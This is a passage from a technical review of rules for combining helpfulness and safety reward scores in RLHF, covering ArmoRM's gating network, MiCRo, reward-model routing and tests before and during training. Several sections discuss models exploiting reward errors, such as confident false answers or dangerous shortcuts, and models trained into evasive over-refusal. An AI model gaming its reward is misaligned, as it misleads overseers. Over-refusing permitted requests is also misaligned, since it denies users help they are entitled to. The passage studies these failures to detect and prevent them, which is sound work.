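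After a search over 24 combinations, the team chose a curvature of 1, a penalty factor of 2 and a threshold of 0. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score:

- u = h + log(1 + s) if s is above 0;
- u = h + 2s if s is at or below 0.

One unit of safety therefore offsets two units of helpfulness when the safety score is negative, and 1/(1 + s) units when it is positive. This rule is much milder than the log-sigmoid sum, which gives a rate of 49 at (4, −2). Enough helpfulness can still make up for any amount of harm. For example, scores of (10, −4) give a reward of 2, more than the 1.69 for (1, 1). The threshold is also fixed on raw scores, so the arbitrary offsets of Bradley-Terry models affect the reward.

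Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, another small model, on the same Anthropic data. A larger Gemma model compared its responses with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum h + s. Excluding ties, the model trained on the transformed reward won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

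The transformation benefited from the search, while the baseline had no tuned weights. The baseline also gave poor answers. When asked for hot dog toppings, it suggested none and added a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. A fair comparison would include several fixed weights, as Wang and colleagues' did.

The team's published results for other settings raise further doubts. Every row in the table compares a model with the same baseline, excluding ties.

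| Curvature | Penalty factor | Threshold | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 7% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 75% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 59% | 63% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 25% | 61% |
| 0 | 1 | −10 | 66% | 51% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 47% | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 67% | 53% |

With a penalty factor of 1, the model won only 7% of helpfulness comparisons, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute to a sharp rise in evasive answers. As the factor rose from 1 to 3, the model became more helpful and less harmless. This is the reverse of the intended effect, since a higher factor penalizes unsafe responses more and so should make the model safer and perhaps more evasive. With no curvature and a factor of 3, the model lost three quarters of the harmlessness comparisons that were not ties.

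With a curvature of 0 and a penalty factor of 1, the transformation only subtracts a constant from the score, which should not affect the trained model. Yet subtracting 5 produced a model that won 67% of comparisons on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness, close to the headline result. If ties count as half a win, it scored 55% on harmlessness, compared with 61% for the chosen setting, so subtracting a constant produced about half of the gain. One possible cause is that the training algorithm subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and needs time to learn the constant. Whatever the cause, single runs of this experiment vary too much to establish that the transformation beats a plain sum.

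## Letting a network choose the weights

Under most of the rules so far, developers set the trade-off between scores through weights, thresholds or reference values. They can instead learn weights that vary by prompt from people's choices between responses. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs described earlier, does this with a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each score. The safety score can then have a large weight for a question about explosives and almost none for a maths problem.

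### How ArmoRM works

Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that derived the log-sigmoid sum) built ArmoRM in 2024 on top of a Llama-3 8B model that was already a Bradley-Terry reward model. They froze this network, so its parameters never changed. For a prompt x and response y, it produces a long list of numbers, or features, f(x, y). A linear layer then predicts 19 ratings from the features:

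r_i(x, y) = w_i · f(x, y), for i = 1 to 19.

The team rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1, then fitted this layer by regression to about 585,000 rated responses from eight datasets. No response has all 19 ratings, so the squared error for each response covers only the ratings it has. Two general datasets and one code dataset supply five ratings each. Of the other four, three measure overall quality and one measures safety. The team kept similar ratings separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and in UltraFeedback, because human annotators rated the first dataset and GPT-4 rated the second.

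The gating network takes the features of the prompt alone, f(x), and passes them through three hidden layers. A final softmax step makes the 19 weights non-negative and makes them add up to 1. The combined reward is

R(x, y) = g₁(x)r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉(x, y),

where g_i(x) is the weight on rating i and r′_i is that rating after a correction for length. To train the gating network, the team used about a million pairs of responses from ten preference datasets and minimised the Bradley-Terry loss

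−log σ(β[R(x, y_chosen) − R(x, y_rejected)]).

Multiplying R by the learned number β converts it into logits. β has to be large because R is a weighted average of ratings between 0 and 1, so its values can differ only slightly. The team started β at 100, which turns a difference of 0.02 in R into 2 logits. A developer who trains a model on R without multiplying it by β will therefore need a much weaker KL penalty.

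The method takes little compute because the large network stays frozen. Wang and colleagues fitted the linear layer on a CPU and trained the gating network on a single GPU.

### The correction for length

Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19. Since the weights cannot be negative, any weighted sum of the raw ratings would favour long responses. The team therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating v from each rating:

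r′_i = r_i − λ_i v.

Each λ_i is chosen so that r′_i and v have a Spearman correlation of zero on UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. If the ordinary (Pearson) correlation had to be zero instead, λ_i would be the covariance of r_i and v divided by the variance of v.

Substituting the corrected ratings into the combined reward gives

R = g₁r₁ + … + g₁₉r₁₉ − (g₁λ₁ + … + g₁₉λ₁₉)v.

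The verbosity rating has λ = 1, which cancels it completely. For the other ratings, λ_i is positive whenever the rating rises with length, so verbosity lowers the reward even though every weight is positive. Suppose the weights are 0.5 on helpfulness, 0.3 on correctness and 0.2 on safety, with λ values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Each point of verbosity then lowers the reward by 0.2 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.31 points.

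Length can still matter on some prompts even when the correlation is zero across a dataset. Removing the correlation also penalises length where a good answer has to be long, as in a proof. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests how far style misleads reward models by pairing right and wrong answers with different levels of detail, so guessing would score 50. Its figures for FsfairX, a single-output Llama-3 model that is probably the one Wang and colleagues froze, can be compared with those Zhang and colleagues give for ArmoRM.

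| Reward model | Right answer more detailed | Same style | Right answer more concise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| ArmoRM | 82.5 | 70.8 | 50.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

ArmoRM scores 6.8 points higher than FsfairX when the right answer is concise and 4.0 points lower when it is detailed, which is what a penalty on verbosity would produce. When both answers have the same style, ArmoRM scores no higher. It seems to be less biased towards length than FsfairX, but no better at identifying the right answer.

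### One exchange rate for each prompt

For any single prompt, ArmoRM is a weighted sum, so the exchange rate between two corrected ratings i and j is g_i(x)/g_j(x) for every response. This assumes that the right rate depends on the prompt but not on how safe or helpful the response already is.

The table illustrates this with the rewards that responses A to D from the earlier example get when a gating network puts a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.7 on safety and the rest on helpfulness.

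| Response | Safety weight 0.1 | Safety weight 0.5 | Safety weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (4, −2) | 3.4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C (−1, 3) | −0.6 | 1 | 1.8 |
| D (3, −1) | 2.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

As the weight on safety rises, the highest-scoring response changes from the unsafe B to the overcautious C. No weight gives the balanced response, A, the highest score without a tie. A developer could use prompt-dependent weights inside a soft minimum or a log-sigmoid sum to favour balanced responses, but there seems to be no published test of this.

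For a given prompt, the formula also sets no limit on how much high scores on some objectives can make up for low scores on others. The ratings set a rough limit because they run from 0 to 1. Leaving aside the length correction, a perfectly safe response with zeros elsewhere scores g_safety, and a completely unsafe one with perfect ratings elsewhere scores 1 − g_safety, so the safe response scores higher if safety has more than half of the weight. But the linear layer can output values below 0 or above 1, and training a model against the reward encourages responses that produce such values.

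Choosing the weights from the prompt alone has two advantages. The features f(x) require no extra computation, because the frozen network already computes them when it scores the response. A model in training also cannot write a response that lowers the weight on safety, because every response to a given prompt gets the same weights.

The drawback is that a prompt's wording can hide its danger, as with the firework question that OpenAI's o3 answered in full. If a gating network gave safety a small weight on such a prompt, that weight would apply even to the most dangerous response. In a longer conversation, the prompt includes the earlier turns, so the model's previous replies can affect the weights.

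### What preference pairs leave undecided

ArmoRM's exchange rates are learned from preference data, not set by hand. About 34% of the preference pairs come from UltraFeedback. About 19% come from the two datasets with safety comparisons, one of which also contains helpfulness comparisons. Because each dataset has its own prompts and judges, the gating network can learn to recognise each kind of prompt and reproduce the standards of the people or models who judged responses to that kind.

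The pairs may also fail to determine the weights. The loss depends only on the weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' ratings. Suppose the chosen response leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on safety. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, its lead in reward is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

Any w above one third predicts the judge's choice, and the loss keeps falling as w approaches 1. Training on this pair alone would therefore move all the weight to helpfulness. Only other pairs with similar prompts can prevent this, so the weights for a rare kind of prompt are based on very little evidence.

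Ratings that nearly duplicate each other cause a further problem. If two ratings always differ by the same amount between the chosen and rejected responses, only the sum of their weights affects the loss, and any split between them fits equally well. Consider two sets of weights:

| Set | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

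Suppose the differences between two responses have a standard deviation of 1 on each rating, the helpfulness and correctness differences have a correlation of 0.98, and the safety differences are uncorrelated with both. One response's lead over the other in combined reward then has a standard deviation of about 0.82 under either set of weights. The two sets disagree about that lead by 0.6 times the gap between the helpfulness and correctness differences, and this disagreement has a standard deviation of only 0.12. They would rank almost every training pair the same way, so noise in the judgements could determine which set training finds.

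The choice between the two sets of weights matters once a model learns to exploit the reward. If the model finds a style of confident, false answer that raises helpfulness by 2 and lowers correctness by 2, the first set raises the reward by 1.2 and the second lowers it by 1.2. The correlation of 0.98 comes from Tsoi and Dönmez, who measured it between ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores, although across prompts.

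Wang and colleagues wanted people to be able to break down ArmoRM's score, for example into 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length. That breakdown is ArmoRM's main selling point, but it is less useful if very different weights fit the data equally well. A large weight on correctness would then be poor evidence that judges cared about correctness. Merging near-duplicate ratings before training the gating network would make its weights easier to interpret.

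### Does the gating network improve accuracy?

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, close to the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. ArmoRM also beat the Bradley-Terry model built on the same base model, and Wang and colleagues credit both the ratings and the gating network for that lead.

| Category | Bradley-Terry | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
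| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

The comparison cannot separate the two causes, because ArmoRM also has the length correction and its gating network learned from pairs that include maths and code. The comparison lacks a version of ArmoRM with one fixed set of weights, fitted to the same million pairs.

A little algebra narrows down the possible explanations. With fixed weights a₁ to a₁₉, the combined reward would be

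a₁w₁ · f(x, y) + … + a₁₉w₁₉ · f(x, y) = (a₁w₁ + … + a₁₉w₁₉) · f(x, y).

This is a single linear output on the frozen features, the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. So either the 19 ratings and the new pairs led to a better linear output, or using a different linear output for each prompt helps.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the weights, although they don't present their results that way. They train a shared network, without freezing it, to produce a Bradley-Terry output and five attribute ratings. In one set of results they average the five ratings, and in another they add an ArmoRM-style gating network. The table shows their Mistral 7B models, all trained on 40,000 comparisons and the 20,000 rated responses in HelpSteer2.

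| Score used | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry output | 95.8 | 60.1 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Plain average of the ratings | 94.4 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Gating network over the ratings | 95.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

Learned weights score about 9 points higher than the plain average. Two of the five ratings are complexity and verbosity, so the plain average gives 40% of its weight to style. Fixed weights that ignored those two ratings might achieve much of the same gain. The results show that the weights matter a great deal, but not that they need to change from prompt to prompt.

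The same approach needs much less data. With 20,000 rated responses and 80,000 comparisons, Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model averaged 90.4 over the four main RewardBench categories, the same as ArmoRM, which used about 16 times as much data. Zhang and colleagues' model scored higher on Chat Hard (85.1 against 76.8) and lower on reasoning (91.3 against 97.3). Some of its efficiency may come from its newer base model, Llama 3.1.

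Most of the improvement probably comes from training the ratings and comparisons together. When the team trained the Mistral ratings without the comparisons, their plain average scored only 66.0, compared with 79.9 after joint training. The team also proves that, under certain conditions, a response's average rating is at least c times its Bradley-Terry score minus a constant. This guarantee covers only the average, so a response could still do very badly on one rating.

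### ArmoRM on newer tests

RewardBench has become too easy to separate strong reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor. Most of its questions have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores about 25% instead of 50%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. ArmoRM is not in the paper's table of the 21 top models, whose scores range from 72.5 to 84.1. Skywork-Reward, a single-output model of the same size and from the same year as ArmoRM, is in the table with 73.1.

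ArmoRM performs better on questions with checkable answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured how well reward models separate right answers from wrong ones on five benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. Averaged over the answers of four language models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward both had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.61, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Neither test gives a developer a reason to prefer learned weights over a good single-output model on accuracy alone.

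### Training a model against learned weights

A gating network learns which ratings explain people's choices between existing responses. During training, the language model then produces new responses, which may differ from one another in ways that the existing pairs did not.

Suppose all the responses to cooking questions in the preference data are equally safe. The safety rating then explains none of the judges' choices, so training with this loss doesn't push the network to put any weight on safety for these prompts. This does no harm when ranking the existing pairs, but if a model later learns to make its recipes sound more helpful by including dangerous shortcuts, the reward will barely fall. The weights depend on which differences were common in the data, so they can miss differences that would matter if they arose.

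No published experiment seems to train the same language model with and without the gating network, but best-of-k selection gives some indirect evidence. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used ArmoRM to pick among sampled answers. Its figures appear to give both the best score reached with any number of samples and the score with the most samples.

| Model that wrote the answers | Best score | Score with most samples |
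|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.4% | 51.2% |

If so, choosing from more samples eventually made the answers 2 to 5 points worse. Errors in the ratings could cause this decline as easily as errors in the weights, and single-output reward models have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues trained language models against their jointly trained reward model, with no KL penalty. As the reward, they used either the Bradley-Terry output alone or its average with the ratings, without the gating network. Training Gemma 2B against an ordinary Bradley-Terry model made its responses score higher on complexity and verbosity but lower on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training it against the joint model's Bradley-Terry output raised all five scores.

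The joint model itself produced those five scores, so the comparison is partly circular. In a related test with GPT-4o as a more independent judge, the model trained against the joint reward was preferred to the ordinary one in 75.7% of comparisons, and the ordinary one was preferred in 23.8%. The experiments support learning from attribute ratings even when a developer then trains on a single output, but they did not test whether learned weights are safe.

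Malik and colleagues found that training can go significantly worse when the reward model and the language model come from different families, so the highest-scoring reward model may not produce the best assistant. ArmoRM's frozen Llama-3 network would therefore be a questionable match for most current models.

### Weights that depend on context

ArmoRM needs hundreds of thousands of ratings. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, avoid most of that cost by learning the scores themselves from ordinary comparisons. They train several heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, along with a small network f that reads the prompt. The probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to y₀ is

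f₁(x)σ(m₁) + … + f_K(x)σ(m_K),

where m_k is the lead of y₁ over y₀ on head k. The heads have no labels, and each one comes to represent a different kind of preference. An extra term in the loss favours equal weights, so that one head does not take over.

This formula averages probabilities, whereas ArmoRM averages scores, and the difference matters for safety. Suppose a response has a helpfulness margin of 4 and a safety margin of −10, with equal weights. The average score is −3, which gives a 5% chance of beating the reference. The average probability is 49%, because extreme harm lowers it little more than moderate harm does, as with the sum of sigmoids in the previous section.

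Prompts alone often don't reveal what a user wants, so a second stage adds a sentence of context, such as an instruction to judge how clear the response is. The team updates the weights with the rule

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−loss/τ),

where the loss is each head's own Bradley-Terry loss and τ controls the speed. With τ = 1, exp(−loss) is simply the probability that the head gave to the judge's choice. If two heads start with equal weights and gave it 90% and 40%, their new weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and context, using only 50 labelled examples for each quality.

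The table shows how often each method's choice matched the preferred response on two test sets. HelpSteer2 has human grades for five qualities, and RPR has preferences on criteria such as humour and scientific rigour.

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Several heads, fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Several heads, weights from prompt and context | 78.3% | 82.2% |
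| Several heads, weights fitted to 16 test examples per quality | 78.8% | 89.7% |
| ArmoRM | 71.1% | 84.0% |

The network scores 2.3 points higher than fixed weights on HelpSteer2 and 3.8 points higher on RPR. This comparison is the closest published test of letting the weights vary, but the network also learned from labelled contexts that the fixed weights did not use. The gain over a single output can also be small. After training on a much larger general set of comparisons, the method scored 81.1% on RPR, against 80.0% for a single output.

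The fourth row, perhaps the most useful to a developer, shows that weights fitted to just 16 labelled examples of each quality did better than the network on both test sets, and much better on RPR. A developer who already knows which quality matters for each type of prompt may benefit from fitting a separate set of fixed weights for each type. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this approach, since the 16 examples came from the test data.

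An unlabelled head could also represent a harmful preference, a risk that labelled heads reduce. Shen and colleagues warn of this and suggest checking each head on safety datasets. If a head gives high scores to responses that people rejected as unsafe, the developer can switch it off.

Another design lets the choice depend on the responses as well as the prompt. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) trains a router that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which of several complete reward models will rank the pair correctly. The method creates the router's training data by running every reward model on pairs with known preferences and recording which ones match the label. Such a router could pick a safety model when one response looks dangerous, even if the prompt seems innocent.

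When a router can choose a different reward model for each pair of responses, the resulting judgements may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose a helpfulness model ranks X above Y above Z, while a safety model ranks Z above X. If the router uses the helpfulness model to compare X with Y and Y with Z, but the safety model to compare X with Z, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. GRPO needs a single score for each response, and no set of scores can represent that cycle, so the method is better suited to training on pairs.

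### Do the labelled ratings measure what they name?

Weights on "correctness" or "safety" mean little if those ratings measure something else. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests five reward models for social bias, including ArmoRM, the only one of the five that predicts a set of named ratings. No published audit seems to check whether all 19 of ArmoRM's ratings measure the qualities they name.

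Nadaf found that ArmoRM's internal components are somewhat specialised by quality. For pairs that test helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, he listed the ten components that contributed most to the score. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the lists for different qualities overlapped by 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, compared with 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork-Reward.

That is weak evidence that the labels are right. A component's contribution was almost uncorrelated with how much the score changed when Nadaf replaced that component's output (average rank correlation −0.03). He also used the average of the 19 ratings' directions for this analysis, so it doesn't test the individual ratings or the gating network. His probes for bias suggest that ArmoRM rewards confident wording and formatting, but he used only two pairs for each.

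Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct check on a similar model, which they trained to predict HelpSteer2's five ratings. They tested it on the *RM-Bench* pairs in which a right and a wrong answer have the same style. The correctness rating should favour the right answer, and the complexity and verbosity ratings should hardly differ. The table gives the right answer's average lead over the wrong one on each normalised rating, with the variance in brackets.

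| Rating | Trained on ratings only | Trained jointly with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.83) | 0.43 (0.62) |
| Correctness | 0.00 (1.55) | 0.43 (0.68) |
| Coherence | 0.07 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.41) |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.29) | −0.02 (0.11) |
| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.01 (0.08) |

In the model trained on ratings only, the correctness rating did not favour right answers on average. The complexity rating varied more than the helpfulness rating, even though the answers in each pair had the same style. When the right answer was the more detailed one, its correctness rating was on average 0.32 lower than the wrong answer's.

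This was a weak model, since the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained only on ratings scored between 49 and 57 on *RM-Bench*, little better than guessing. ArmoRM scored 67.8, so its ratings are presumably better. Joint training also corrected much of the problem, since the correctness rating then favoured right answers and the style ratings hardly varied. But a gating network can give a large weight to a rating named "correctness" that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

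## Choosing a rule and testing it

A developer choosing among these rules can start with responses that the rules rank differently. The table shows the reward that each rule gives responses A to D from the earlier example. The gate is the one Llama 2 uses for an untagged prompt, shown before whitening. Its threshold of 0.15 equals −1.73 logits. The last row assumes a gating network that puts 90% of the weight on safety because the prompt looks risky.

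| Rule | A (1, 1) | B (4, −2) | C (−1, 3) | D (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of 0.7 on safety | 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2's gate | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Minimum | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Soft minimum, t = 1 | 1 | −1.31 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.63 | −2.15 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Learned weights, 0.9 on safety | 1 | −1.4 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

Only the minimum, the soft minimum and the log-sigmoid sum put the balanced response, A, first. No fixed weights can do this without a tie, because A's reward is always 1, while C gets more than 1 if safety has more than half of the weight and B gets more than 1 if it has less. The gate ranks D above A because it ignores safety above the threshold. A developer who wants D first and B last needs a gate, since any weights that put D above A also put B above D.

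The three rules that favour A rank all four responses in the same order, so the ranking gives no reason to choose one rule over another. However, they favour A over B by different amounts. With γ = 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 20 under the minimum, 10 under the soft minimum and 4.6 under the log-sigmoid sum, though a different KL penalty would change these figures. All three rules give C and D the same reward unless the developer raises the reference for safety.

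### Asking people which response is better

Few people can state an exchange rate in logits, but most can say which of two responses they prefer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* makes a similar point: to judge under stated numerical weights, an expert has to be able to quantify each quality first. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) therefore learns from comparisons alone. A developer can do the same with the people responsible for the model's behaviour, such as those who write its safety policy:

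1. List the main types of prompt, such as everyday questions, medical questions and requests with both harmless and harmful uses.
2. For each type, sample responses from the starting model and calculate their margins.
3. Choose pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer. Include pairs where both responses are good, where both are poor, and where one is clearly unsafe.
4. Show people each pair in random order, without the scores, and ask which response the model should give.
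5. Vary the gaps until people split about evenly.

If people split evenly between responses with margins of (1, 1) and (1.8, 0.5), then at that level a gain of 0.8 logits of helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.5 logits of safety. The next table shows how many logits of helpfulness make up for that loss under each rule, from five starting points.

| Rule | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, −1.5) | (−1, 3) | (−4, −4) |
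|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of 0.7 on safety | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Llama 2's gate | 0 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| Minimum | never | never | never | 0 | never |
| Soft minimum, t = 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | never | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 0.99 | 0.80 | never | 0.04 | 0.50 |

"Never" means that no gain in helpfulness is enough, and 0 means that the loss of safety doesn't lower the reward at all.

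If people give about the same answer at every level, a weighted sum fits, with weights set by that answer. If the answer is steady within each type of prompt but differs between types, each type needs its own weights. A gating network makes sense when there are too many types to list. If people refuse any trade below some level of safety and don't care about extra safety above it, a gate fits.

The soft minimum fits people whose answers depend only on the gap between the two scores. The log-sigmoid sum fits people who demand less as both scores get worse, from 0.99 to 0.50 in the table. The (−1, 3) column shows that most of these rules would reward trading some of a safe but unhelpful response's safety for a very small gain in helpfulness, and people may object to that on dangerous prompts.

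*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that a non-linear rule can favour one policy when applied to each response's scores and another when applied to average scores. Questions used to choose a rule should therefore ask about single responses. Someone who answers with a rate, such as "at most one harmful response in a thousand", is describing a limit on the share of harmful responses.

Choices between single responses reveal how people rank them, but training also depends on the distances between rewards. Decision theorists have a test for this. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides that draws on a textbook by Keeney and Raiffa, covers the independence conditions that determine which formula fits a person's preferences. For the additive condition, a developer could describe two models:

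- Half of model X's responses have margins of (2, 2) and half have (−2, −2).
- Half of model Y's responses have margins of (2, −2) and half have (−2, 2).

Both models have the same spread of helpfulness scores and of safety scores. Someone who finds the models equally good can use a rule that transforms each score separately and adds the results, such as the log-sigmoid sum, which averages −2.25 for both. Someone who prefers X, because half of its responses are both helpful and safe, needs a minimum, a soft minimum or a product. The minimum averages 0 for X and −2 for Y, and the product of the two probabilities averages 0.40 for X and 0.10 for Y. The product and the log-sigmoid sum rank single responses identically, so only a question that compares whole sets of responses, like this one, can show which of the two rules fits someone's preferences.

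Finally, the developer can check how often each candidate rule predicts choices that weren't used to select it. With 200 pairs and about 80% agreement, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a small lead doesn't justify choosing a more complicated rule. The most informative pairs are those on which the candidates disagree. For example, the minimum ranks scores of (1, 1) above (0.6, 4), while the log-sigmoid sum ranks them the other way.

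### What the scores can support

The reward models may be too unreliable to support the rule that people's answers favor. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.) provides one way to measure this noise. It includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. A developer can similarly collect responses to one prompt that people consider equally safe and measure the spread of their safety scores.

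Suppose the safety and helpfulness scores have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The gap between the two scores has a typical error of √2, or about 1.4 logits. Under a soft minimum with temperature t, the exchange rate is the exponential of the gap divided by t. An error of 1.4 logits changes that rate by a factor of 4 at t = 1, but by only 1.6 at t = 3. A temperature well below the error in the gap mostly amplifies noise. With the same noise, a gate rejects 31% of responses whose true safety is half a logit above the threshold.

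Noise can also vary greatly between qualities. The 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list chose the right response on 88–97% of safety questions but only 35–66% of questions about following precise instructions. The minimum of two such scores would often depend on errors in the instruction-following score. Averaging the scores from several copies of the weaker reward model before taking the minimum would help.

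The developer should check calibration separately. Among human-labelled pairs where the reward model scores one response 2 logits higher, humans should prefer that response about 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 73% of the time, that rate corresponds to a lead of 1 logit, so the developer should halve the scores before using them in a minimum or log-sigmoid sum. Calibration matters less for a weighted sum, because a sweep over weights also corrects for scores that are uniformly too large.

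Rescaling cannot fix a reward model that measures the wrong thing. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their reward models on helpfulness questions whose wrong answers look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. The models trained on harmlessness did better on these questions than those trained on helpfulness. A high helpfulness score may therefore mean only that a response looks helpful, and in that case any rule that rewards the score will reward responses for looking helpful.

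### Tests before training

Best-of-k selection tests a rule without training anything. The developer samples, say, 64 responses to each of 300 prompts, scores them once, and uses each candidate rule to select the best response to each prompt from this shared set. Helpfulness and safety should conflict on many of the prompts. Reading the selected responses is most useful where two rules lead to different selections, and a refusal or a dangerous answer among them is usually easy to spot.

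The developer should then remove one score at a time and count how often the winner changes. With a weight of 0.7 on safety, C wins among A to D with or without the helpfulness score, so helpfulness has no effect on the choice. Under the minimum rule, A wins, and removing either score changes the winner.

If removing the safety score changes the winner on only 1% of risky prompts, safety probably has too little weight or too little spread. If removing helpfulness changes almost nothing, training may well produce a model that refuses too often. But removing one of two near-duplicate scores has little effect even when the pair dominates the reward, so the developer should also remove them together. A score that is pure noise changes many winners, so people should compare the winners with and without it.

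Repeating the test at several values of k shows whether the rule still works under stronger selection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that drawing more samples makes it easier to find responses that exploit a reward model's errors. *APLOT* (2025) tests for this with 300 unfamiliar prompts and a much larger reward model as the judge. The judge's score should keep rising with the training score as k grows. If the judge's score levels off or falls, the combined reward has stopped tracking quality.

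Best-of-k can't show everything that training will do, because it stays close to the starting model. Its KL divergence is at most log k − (k − 1)/k, which is 3.2 for k = 64. Wang and colleagues, who derived the log-sigmoid sum, examined trained models with a KL divergence of about 14. Best-of-k would need more than 3 million samples per prompt to reach that divergence. They also found that best-of-k and training produced quite different scores. The best of 191 responses still reflected the starting model's tendency to be less safe when it was more helpful, while training moved the model towards responses with a high combined reward.

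### Tests during training

The most basic test is to plot each score separately, before weighting. Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in a run that would have looked like a success from the combined reward alone.

Even a real improvement in training reward may not carry over to new prompts. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a rule that corrects for correlated rewards and compares it with GDPO, using rewards for accuracy, format and length. Over seven runs, the new rule's combined reward during training averaged 1.130, against 1.089 for GDPO. On 500 evaluation prompts, its accuracy was 0.008 lower than GDPO's, a difference that chance could easily explain.

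The same work shows why a few runs are not enough. With three pairs of runs, the smallest p-value a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give is 0.25, however large the difference. Reaching the usual 0.05 threshold takes at least six pairs. A developer who can't run that many can at least repeat the baseline to see how much results vary by chance.

Developers should also compare rules at equal KL divergence, since a model may look safer only because it has changed less. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* fixes the target KL divergence at 0.1 rather than the penalty. Wang and colleagues train models with each rule at several penalties and plot quality against KL divergence, which also shows where quality starts to fall.

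The evaluators should differ from the reward models used in training. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, show how much this can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer health questions, using graders of four sizes and an ordinary weighted average of the criteria. The table gives each trained model's score from its own grader and from the largest grader.

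| Grader in training | Score from that grader | Score from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The smallest grader gave the highest score to the model that the largest grader rated worst. Small graders may be more lenient, so the gap doesn't measure exploitation exactly. The last row isn't reassuring either, because the same grader appears twice. Wang and colleagues used two evaluators, a larger reward model and a prompted language model. They showed the language model each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever response comes first, then sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

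Even with good evaluators, average scores can hide lopsided responses, as they did for the earlier mixture of B and C. The developer should therefore also measure the share of responses that pass on every quality.

An evaluation should count refusals separately on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look dangerous. A model can get an excellent safety score while refusing more of the harmless prompts, as the evasive answers under one setting of the Inada transformation showed.

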